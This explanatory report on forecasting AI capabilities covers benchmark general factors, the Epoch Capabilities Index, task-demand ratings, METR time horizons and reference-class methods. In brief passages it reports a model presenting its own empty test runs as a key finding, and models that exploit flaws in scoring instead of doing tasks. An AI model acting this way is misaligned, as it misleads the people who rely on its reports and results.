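Scores on AI benchmarks correlate strongly, even more strongly than people's scores on intelligence tests, but the same model can be nearly perfect on one benchmark and fail most of another. The choice of comparison task therefore matters more than it would if all AI abilities rose together. In that case, a system that improved at mathematics would also improve at law and at loading dishwashers, so a forecaster could use almost any task.

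### How to find a general factor

To look for a general factor, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. From each score, they subtract the test's average, then divide by the test's standard deviation, so each entry shows how far a model is above or below average on that test. Then they calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.

Next they look for the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and the share of the variation it captures is a common measure of how strong the general factor is. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is

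$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With five tests and a correlation of 0.71, for example, the share is 77%. If the five tests were completely unrelated, it would still be 20%, because a component that copied one test would capture a fifth of the variation. The baseline for K tests is therefore 1/K, not zero, and chance can push the share much higher when there are only a few models. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, a related method that tries to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each.

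### General factors in language models

The largest of these studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), analyzed 591 models' scores on 12 tests, after removing near-copies from a public collection. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a stronger factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

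The highest figure, 90% of the variance explained by the first component, comes from the smallest sample. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gathered scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores were missing. The 90% figure covers only the 19 models that had results on all five core benchmarks.

Tests on the same subject do not always correlate strongly. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, while medical knowledge and business ethics correlated very strongly. The low correlation is probably due to noise, since the two sets had only 51 and 41 questions and models averaged about 32% on them, not far above what guessing would give. Even so, a forecaster who chose a comparison task by its subject would have picked the least correlated pair in the table.

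Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since late 2024, when labs began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%. However, the 64% figure is based on only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

He also subtracted the general factor and found that seven of the ten correlations between tests were then negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialization. Most of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. When a factor weights five tests almost equally, each model's leftover scores add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own overall level on one test has to be below it on others. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

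### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the idea of a general factor into a running score. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using the ability-difficulty model with one addition:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. It can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models' scores link their benchmarks. For example, if many models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is.

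A benchmark's slope makes a large difference to how much scores rise as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but a model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The scale's units are arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra first with 166. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a new record of 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. A model's score can change after its release because Epoch refits the scale as results come in. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2.

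There is good evidence that this one number captures something real. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with an index built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper on which this number is based, used an early version of it to predict models' time horizons. That version accounted for 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Anyone who must rely on past scores is therefore usually better off combining many tests than using one.

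Even with a correlation of 0.95 over several years of models, indexes can rank models released close together differently. Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), using another composite index, put Astra five points behind. The scales differ, so the gaps aren't comparable in size, but the order is reversed.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the companies train their models for different things.

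Newer results also point to specialization. Lee scores Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164 on a version of the index that uses only software benchmarks, though Astra led overall and set a record in mathematics. If software scores rise about as fast as the main index, the three-point gap is roughly 11 weeks of progress. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 professional fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the paper judged it bad at software engineering.

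### Nearly perfect at mathematics, poor at freelancing

Differences between leading models are small compared with the differences between one model's scores on two benchmarks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the tier saturated.

On the Remote Labor Index, the same model scored about 21%. This benchmark tests whether AI systems can complete real freelance projects from start to finish, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A project counts as a success only if the result is at least as good as a professional's. The 21% comes from a table in Anthropic's November 2026 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3%.

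Someone who judged by human difficulty would have expected the scores to be the other way round, since most mathematicians would struggle with Tier 4, while nobody needs to be among the best in the world to do any one project in the index. The contrast is a little less strange than it looks, because few people who can do research mathematics could also produce a professional animation, and no single freelancer could complete the whole index.

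A simpler set of office tasks gives similar results. Epoch AI tried models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one project, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of its test runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

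Much of the gap between 65% and zero comes from how people score the work. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. A benchmark that awards partial credit can therefore be a misleading comparison for a job where one serious mistake spoils the result, even when both involve the same work.

The choice of tasks also makes AI look somewhat worse, because Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that six models, including the top two on the ECI, still didn't meet the employee standard.

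### The consultants and the jagged frontier

People often call such an uneven capability profile "jagged", after the 2023 paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They gave 758 management consultants realistic work and let some use GPT-4. On 18 product-development tasks, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced results that graders rated over 40% better.

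In another task, the consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting, so the consultants had little warning that AI would help with one and mislead them on the other.

The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are. It also measured people working with AI, and a consultant who spotted the model's mistake would have done no worse, so part of the 19 points reflects how readily people accepted a plausible answer. Still, success on 18 tasks was a poor guide to performance on another task in the same profession.

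*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues, found the same unevenness across many fields. It concludes that AI had passed experts on many well-defined tasks whose results are easy to evaluate, but that people kept an advantage in long projects, unfamiliar problems, knowing when they were wrong, learning from few examples and physical work.

The time allowed could reverse the comparison between AI agents and human experts. In one set of results on RE-Bench, the machine learning benchmark, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. A forecaster who knew only the two-hour result would have badly misjudged the 32-hour result, even though the field was the same.

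Some of the review's evidence was already becoming outdated. Margondai and colleagues' evidence on unfamiliar problems came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which leading models scored under 5% in 2025, while people succeeded in 62% of attempts. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series. AI's abilities were still uneven, but it was now weak in different areas.

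### High correlations with very different levels

It may seem that AI can't have both a strong general factor and such uneven scores. A small invented example shows that it can.

| | Mathematics | Fixing software | Freelance projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| **Model B** | 70% | 55% | 10% |
| **Model C** | 90% | 70% | 15% |

Models that score higher on one task score higher on all of them, and the correlations between tasks are all exactly 1. A single factor would account for all of the variance. But every model scores far higher in mathematics than on freelance projects. Someone who saw Model C score 90% in mathematics and expected about the same on freelance projects would be wrong by 75 percentage points.

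A factor analysis can't detect this gap because it first subtracts each test's average, leaving only how models compare with one another. If every freelance score in the table were 50 points higher, the correlations and the general factor would be the same.

So a comparison task can rank models correctly on the target task and still give a bad forecast of how well any of them will do. Mathematics scores would be enough for a company to choose the best of these three models for freelance work. But to decide whether to replace its freelancers, the company would also need some results on freelance projects, to know how well the best model does such work.

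A few such results can be enough for a useful prediction. In the table, a forecaster who knew both scores for Models A and B could work out that 20 more points in mathematics go with 5 more on freelance projects. Given Model C's 90% in mathematics, they would correctly predict its 15% on freelance projects. This works only while the relationship holds and until the mathematics test saturates.

Epoch's formula includes a benchmark's difficulty, D, as well as a model's capability, C, so a model with one capability value can have very different scores on different benchmarks. GPT-5 mini had an index value of about 142, but Epoch AI recorded 78% for it on a practice version of a mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath. Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it, so D is unknown for a target task that no model has attempted, even if C is known very accurately.

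A forecaster could fit the formula to the freelance results of two models. GPT-6 Astra, at 169 on the index, succeeded at about 21% of projects, and Fable 5.2, at 174, succeeded at 41.3%. A difficulty of about 176 and a slope of about 0.19 would reproduce both scores. A formula with two unknowns can always fit two results, so this fit is no evidence that the formula suits freelance work. It does give a prediction to check against the next model. The two scores also show that a model only five points higher on the index can score about twice as high on a particular benchmark.

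### Why the scores correlate

Even for ranking models, the correlation is useful only if it holds for new models and new tasks, and whether it does depends on what causes it.

Scores may rise together because the tests draw on a shared ability. A model that is better at following an argument should do better at mathematics, law and programming. If that is the main cause, a gain on one of these tests is a good reason to expect gains on the others. But the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out over a century ago that a general factor can appear without a single shared ability, when each test uses many small skills and the sets of skills overlap.

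The scores might instead rise together because companies work on many skills at once. If a school hires better teachers in every subject, its physics and music results will both improve, even though physics lessons don't make students better at music. AI companies likewise give each new model more data and computing power, and train it separately for mathematics, programming and other skills. If this explains the correlation, a company that put all its effort into one skill could raise that score without raising the others.

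Krakauer tested part of this explanation by removing the trend over time. Release dates accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each of the five core benchmarks. With that trend removed, the first component's share fell from 90% but was still 77%, so models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

This shows that the passage of time can't be the whole explanation, but differences in effort still could be. Two models released in the same week can differ greatly in size and cost. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. None of these studies compared models with equal budgets. A better test would be to train copies of one model on a single skill and measure whether the other skills improved.

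The benchmarks may also account for some of the correlation. Most of the tests in these studies are written questions with answers that are easy to mark. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered spatial ability, and several were sections of the same exam, MMLU. They acknowledge that this narrow range may have inflated their general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure as partly a criticism of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

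A broader table would probably show weaker correlations, especially if it included specialized systems, such as the robot models that beat general-purpose models at opening doors but not at following instructions. Deep Blue would be an even more extreme case, with the best chess score of its time and no ability at any other task.

All three causes probably contribute, but the existing data can't show how much each does. All three suggest that models which do well on similar tests will also do well on a new written test with clear answers. The choice of benchmarks gives a reason to doubt that prediction for cooking, nursing or running a company, because few such tasks were in the tables that produced the general factor.

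Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, suggests judging an abstract quantity like this by how well it predicts future scores, without settling what it really is. The published results only partly show how well it does this. Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, but they had fitted it to those same scores. A harder test would be to hide a benchmark completely, predict how the models will rank on it from their other results, and then repeat this with benchmarks that are less and less like the rest.

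## Can measured difficulty predict where AI succeeds?

When no model has tried a task, researchers have to estimate from the task itself how hard it is for AI. Some rate what the task demands, some measure how long people take to do it, and others train a program to predict a model's result from the task's wording.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from medicine to everyday life. The last two, volume and atypicality, cover what the researchers call extraneous demands. Volume is how long a competent person would need to read and finish the question, and atypicality is how unlikely the question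 is to have already appeared in textbooks or on the web. Each question also has a rating for how hard it is to get right by guessing.

The scales run from 0 to "5 or above". In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that a question's level depends on how many people someone would have to ask to get a right answer. At level 3, a group of 10<sup>3</sup> people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who gets the question right. This means that about 26% of people would answer correctly at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3.

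The language model GPT-4o assigned the ratings using a written description of each level, with three examples, but nobody tested the questions on thousands of people. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on common ratings. GPT-4o's ratings came close to theirs, averaging 0.86 on an agreement index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

One of the rated questions is a medical problem about a 58-year-old man.

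| Kind of demand | GPT-4o's ratings |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Applied sciences, including medicine 5; natural sciences 4; mathematics and other formal sciences 2; social sciences 0; everyday knowledge 0 |
| Reasoning | Logical reasoning 3; quantitative reasoning 2; spatial reasoning 0; forming new concepts 0; modeling other minds 0 |
| Language and attention | Understanding text 3; finding specific details 2; expressing ideas 1 |
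| Managing one's own thinking | Picking out relevant information 2; critical thinking 2; knowing what one doesn't know 1 |
| Extraneous | Atypicality 3; volume 2 |

According to these ratings, the question is hard mainly because it takes specialized medical knowledge. A model that is very good at mathematics but knows little medicine should fail it. A forecaster who treated it as a calculation problem would therefore have picked the wrong comparison task.

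Benchmark names can mislead in the same way. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable ability on nearly all the other scales. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time contain almost no hard questions, so they can't separate a good model from an excellent one.

### From ratings to an ability profile

A model's score on a test depends on which questions the test includes. In Burden's example, the share of mazes a system solves changes with the choice of mazes, but the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve does not. Zhou and colleagues look for an equivalent limit on each of their scales.

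To measure knowledge of natural science, the researchers kept only the questions on which no other scale has a higher rating. They left out the problem about the 58-year-old man, for example, because it is rated 4 for natural science but 5 for applied science. This left about 3,800 questions for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, which got 62% of them right. They then fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so the model's ability in natural science is 4.3.

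Zhou and colleagues calculate that the model's score would have fallen below 40% if the test had contained hundreds of copies of its hardest questions. The model's ability would still have been 4.3. This ability measure also doesn't depend on any other model's results, unlike a general factor or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Repeating this on every scale gives an ability profile. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, and its high ability on the third won't make up for that.

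The 15 models in the study differed in their relative strengths as well as their overall ability. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic and mathematics, and also at questions about what other people think, though only about 300 questions tested this last ability. A small reasoning model can therefore do well at logic but poorly on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

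The numbers are less reliable for the strongest models. The battery has few questions at level 5, and the best models still got many of those right, so their curves never fall to 50% within the range of the data. The researchers completed the curves by assuming that every model would score zero at an imaginary level 20, and they gave this assumption half the weight in the fit. An ability of 6 or 7 therefore partly reflects that assumption.

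### Predictions for new tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate program for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared these programs with two others that used the question's wording instead. One was a small language model that they fine-tuned (trained further), and the other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

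The table shows how often each program correctly ranked a pair of questions when the model had got one right and the other wrong. Guessing would give 50%. The last column comes from the *Nature* supplement, for which Zhou and colleagues used only GPT-4o's rating, from 1 to 5, of how difficult each question seemed. The figures are averages weighted towards the more accurate models.

| What was new to the program | All ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings | One difficulty rating |
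|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 84% | 84% | 81% | 73% |
| The whole task | 81% | 79% | 74% | 70% |
| The whole benchmark | 75% | 69% | 48% | 70% |

The ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new benchmarks, which are closer to a forecaster's situation. Their predicted chances of success were also more accurate there, differing from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model and 11 for word embeddings.

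The last column shows that a single guess at how hard a question is works surprisingly well. Predictions based on it were right for 70% of the pairs on new benchmarks, and adding detail about different demands raised that by only 5 points. On new tasks, the detail added 11 points. Splitting difficulty into parts clearly helps, but much of the predictive power comes from a general sense of overall difficulty.

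The method also did worse for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested and the kind forecasters care about most. On new benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues ranked 71% of pairs correctly for o1, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model ranked 70% correctly for o1, so the method's advantage had almost disappeared. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge o1. If they are right, the models of 2026 would be even harder to predict with these questions, because they would answer nearly all of them correctly.

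The new benchmarks weren't very different from the old ones, either. All 20 consisted of written questions, most of which the researchers took from the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences. So the test doesn't show how well the ratings would predict success at running a shop.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty with a single number, the time it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon using a success rate of 50% instead of 80%.

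METR tests models on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It times most of these tasks by hiring professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and giving them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. The professionals have never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task with what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code well would be faster.

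Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ability-difficulty model again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR estimates *h* and β separately for each model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

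$$\text{horizon}_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and an eighth if β is 2/3.

The table applies each of those two values of β to the Mythos preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The values are illustrations, not METR's estimates.

| | β = 1 | β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
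| 50% horizon | 12.4 hours | 24.8 hours |
| Chance of success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 89% |
| Chance of success on a 40-hour task | 24% | 42% |
| 99% horizon | 7.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The two curves are close together for a one-hour task but far apart for a week's work. They also show how much shorter a task has to be before a model is nearly certain to succeed. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

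### How accurate are the horizons?

METR's estimates of the 50% horizon have risen from a few minutes to about half a day in three years of model releases.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
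| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, shortly before METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. It had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Since May it has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

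Horizons also depend on the mix of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

The growth rate seems more reliable than individual horizons. The best horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every four months if the calculation starts in 2023. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts as well as their successes. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

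### Why a two-hour horizon doesn't cover every two-hour task

A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. METR checked this for GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes, using tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

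If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of completing each task, it would have succeeded on all six attempts for fewer than 2% of the tasks. So something other than length decides most of the individual results. The time a task takes humans predicts how many two-hour tasks a model will complete, but doesn't reliably predict which ones.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several factors of ten. If horizons in some other job were 100 times shorter than in software, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of about seven minutes in that job. A forecaster therefore can't use a software horizon to predict when AI will do the other job unless somebody has measured the gap.

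Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. AI did worse on messier tasks in METR's original study, and in later work its scores dropped substantially when METR judged results as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

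This fits the view that AI improves fastest where a verifier can check the answer. It also means the horizons have come mainly from tasks where that view predicts AI will do best.

### Predicting a score from the wording

The most convenient method would be a program that reads a question and predicts whether a model will answer it correctly, because nobody would have to write scales or time people. AI researchers call this an assessor. It learns from a record of which questions the model got right and wrong, then estimates the model's chance of success on a new one.

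Assessors can save money and prevent mistakes. In their survey of earlier work, Zhou and colleagues describe a small language model trained to predict which questions a larger one would get wrong. It screened out nearly half of the failures without running the larger model. Its usefulness would also depend on how many questions it screened out that the larger model would have answered correctly. Another assessor, by Schellaert and colleagues, covered more than 100 tasks and predicted success better than the models' own confidence did.

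Other researchers have tried to predict a new model's results from a few tested examples. Pacchiardi and colleagues combined the records of several models so that the assessor could make predictions about a new one after it had answered fewer questions. Polo and colleagues used other models' results to find the most informative questions in a benchmark, then estimated a new model's score on the whole benchmark from those alone. But this method depends on already having a measure of each question's difficulty, so it can't be used to predict results on a question that no model has answered.

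Predictions from wording tend to fail when the questions change. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the program that used word embeddings ranked 85% of pairs correctly for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks it ranked only 40% correctly, which is worse than chance, because it usually gave the higher chance of success to the question GPT-4o got wrong. This is probably because it had learned which subjects and phrases went with right answers in the familiar benchmarks, and those associations were misleading in the new ones.

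The fine-tuned language model did better on new benchmarks, ranking 74% of pairs correctly for GPT-4o. But the success rates it predicted differed from the actual rates by an average of 14 percentage points. Training it also took 300 hours on a powerful graphics processor for each model, while the program that used demand ratings took four seconds to train once GPT-4o had rated the questions.

An assessor that works only on familiar questions makes the same mistake as a person who judges tasks by surface resemblance. For example, if a model does well on questions containing chemical formulas, the assessor might predict success on any question that contains one.

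### When human difficulty is informative

METR's results seem to contradict the school mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems regardless of how hard people found them. If human difficulty were unrelated to AI difficulty, METR's curves would be flat. The two findings can be reconciled in several ways, which suggest when human difficulty is worth using to predict AI success.

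The range of difficulty probably matters most. Suppose 90% of the adults who tried the hardest school problems had failed. A group of 28 people would have a 95% chance of including someone who could solve one, which corresponds to about level 1.5 on the scales that Zhou and colleagues use. So problems ranging from trivial to nearly impossible for an ordinary adult would all fall in the bottom third of a scale that goes up to 5. The correspondence is rough, since GPT-4o assigned the levels. But it suggests that the share of people who fail is a poor measure for comparing hard tasks, because it approaches 100% long before the tasks stop getting harder.

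Within such a narrow range, a model's mistakes may have little to do with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that models, especially weak ones, don't always reach 100% success even at the lowest difficulty levels. They suggest treating the success rate at those levels as a model's basic reliability, independent of what the question demands. ChatGPT failed a fifth of the school problems, and most of those failures could have been of this kind.

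METR's tasks cover a much wider range, from short ones to some that take people more than a day of work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose at all across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose almost in a straight line across shorter tasks and across longer ones.

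If a model can do three-minute software tasks, a forecaster can therefore be fairly optimistic about 30-minute ones. The forecaster should be much less optimistic about going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though that is also a tenfold increase. School mathematics problems usually take a few minutes. If mathematics has a similar flat stretch, the problems Dreyfuss and Raux studied may fall within it, but nobody has tested this.

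The two studies also measured human difficulty differently. Many people fail a question because they never learned a particular fact, which a language model may well know. A task that takes people a long time usually involves many steps, and each step is another chance for an AI to go wrong. For example, if a model had a 1% chance of a fatal mistake for every minute of human work, it would complete 90% of ten-minute tasks but only 49% of 70-minute ones. Working time would therefore predict AI success better than human failure rates, at least when the model can't notice and fix its mistakes.

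It also helps to compare tasks of the same kind. METR's tasks come mostly from software and closely related fields. Across fields, AI can have very different chances of success on tasks that take people the same amount of time, as the contrast between language models at programming and robots at housework shows.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues tested language models on questions from several subjects. They found that the models did better on questions people find easy, but that even the larger models made mistakes at every level of difficulty. Human difficulty therefore predicted average performance but did not guarantee that a model would answer a particular easy question correctly. They also reported that people's predictions of AI performance become less reliable as the systems become more capable.

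Human difficulty is therefore most useful for comparing groups of tasks within one field, when the tasks differ greatly in length or in how many people can do them. It is much less useful for predicting which of two similar tasks a model will fail, or for comparing tasks from different fields. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants used it to predict single results on short problems, which is where it works worst.

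### Memorized questions, messy work and missing abilities

A model may get a question right because it has already seen the answer, in which case its success is no evidence that it can answer similar new questions. The atypicality scale is meant to account for this, but it measures only how likely a question is to have appeared somewhere, and people outside an AI company usually can't check whether a model trained on it.

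Zhou and colleagues predicted success using only a question's atypicality, its volume and how guessable it is, ignoring knowledge and reasoning. They still ranked 74% of pairs correctly on familiar tasks and 64% on new benchmarks. A good part of what benchmarks measure therefore seems to be how familiar, long or guessable their questions are.

They also describe a medical question about the right manual treatment for a patient's back pain. Both the human raters and GPT-4o rated its demand for medical knowledge at the highest level, yet GPT-4o answered it correctly. There were ten answers to choose from, so GPT-4o could have guessed correctly. It could also have memorized the answer, or the raters could have overestimated the difficulty. One correct answer isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

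METR's tasks carry some of the same risk, since a model may have seen similar code. METR keeps some tasks private, and its staff look for runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Success in those runs would also be weak evidence of the ability the task was supposed to test.

Real work is harder to rate and to time than test questions. Timing a programmer who fixes an isolated bug is easier than timing a manager who spends months winning over a reluctant colleague. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about METR's benchmark, argues that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. It predicts that building and timing such tasks will become exponentially more expensive while the results become less meaningful. One alternative it mentions is to have AI judges estimate how long a task would take people, after checking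 the judges against tasks with known times. That would be cheaper, but the judges could still be wrong about unfamiliar tasks.

All these methods have too little data on abilities that no model has yet. An assessor learns from a model's successes and failures, and if there are only failures, it can't distinguish a task that the next model will manage from one that no model will manage for decades. Similarly, if a model failed every task of some kind, short and long alike, METR's curve would set no lower limit on its horizon.

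Rating demands looks more promising here, since people can describe what a task requires before any model can do it. But the present scales cover only written questions. Zhou and colleagues left out robotics and images, and their scales don't fully cover navigation. They propose adding scales for these and a second set of levels, from 5 to 10, for the hardest questions. A forecaster could then rate the demands of loading a dishwasher or running a company. To estimate the chance of success from those ratings, though, someone would still have to test models on tasks with the same demands.

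## How should a forecaster choose a comparison task?

Most tasks people ask about have no demand ratings or measured time horizons, so forecasters still have to reason from results on other tasks. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the similar problem of choosing which past cases to use when predicting a new one.

### Reference-class forecasting

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand, such as a novel's plot and author, from how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. They found that people rely mainly on what they know about the case at hand. For example, people plan a project by imagining its steps. Each possible delay seems unlikely, so they ignore the substantial chance that at least one will happen. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy and suggested asking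 instead how long such projects usually take.

Kahneman and Tversky's method begins with a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes are known. The forecaster guesses the outcome of the new case, then moves the guess toward the class average. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, and books of that type average 4,000. If the editor can correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, the method gives a weight of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The editor then keeps 60% of the 8,000-copy difference and predicts 8,800. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

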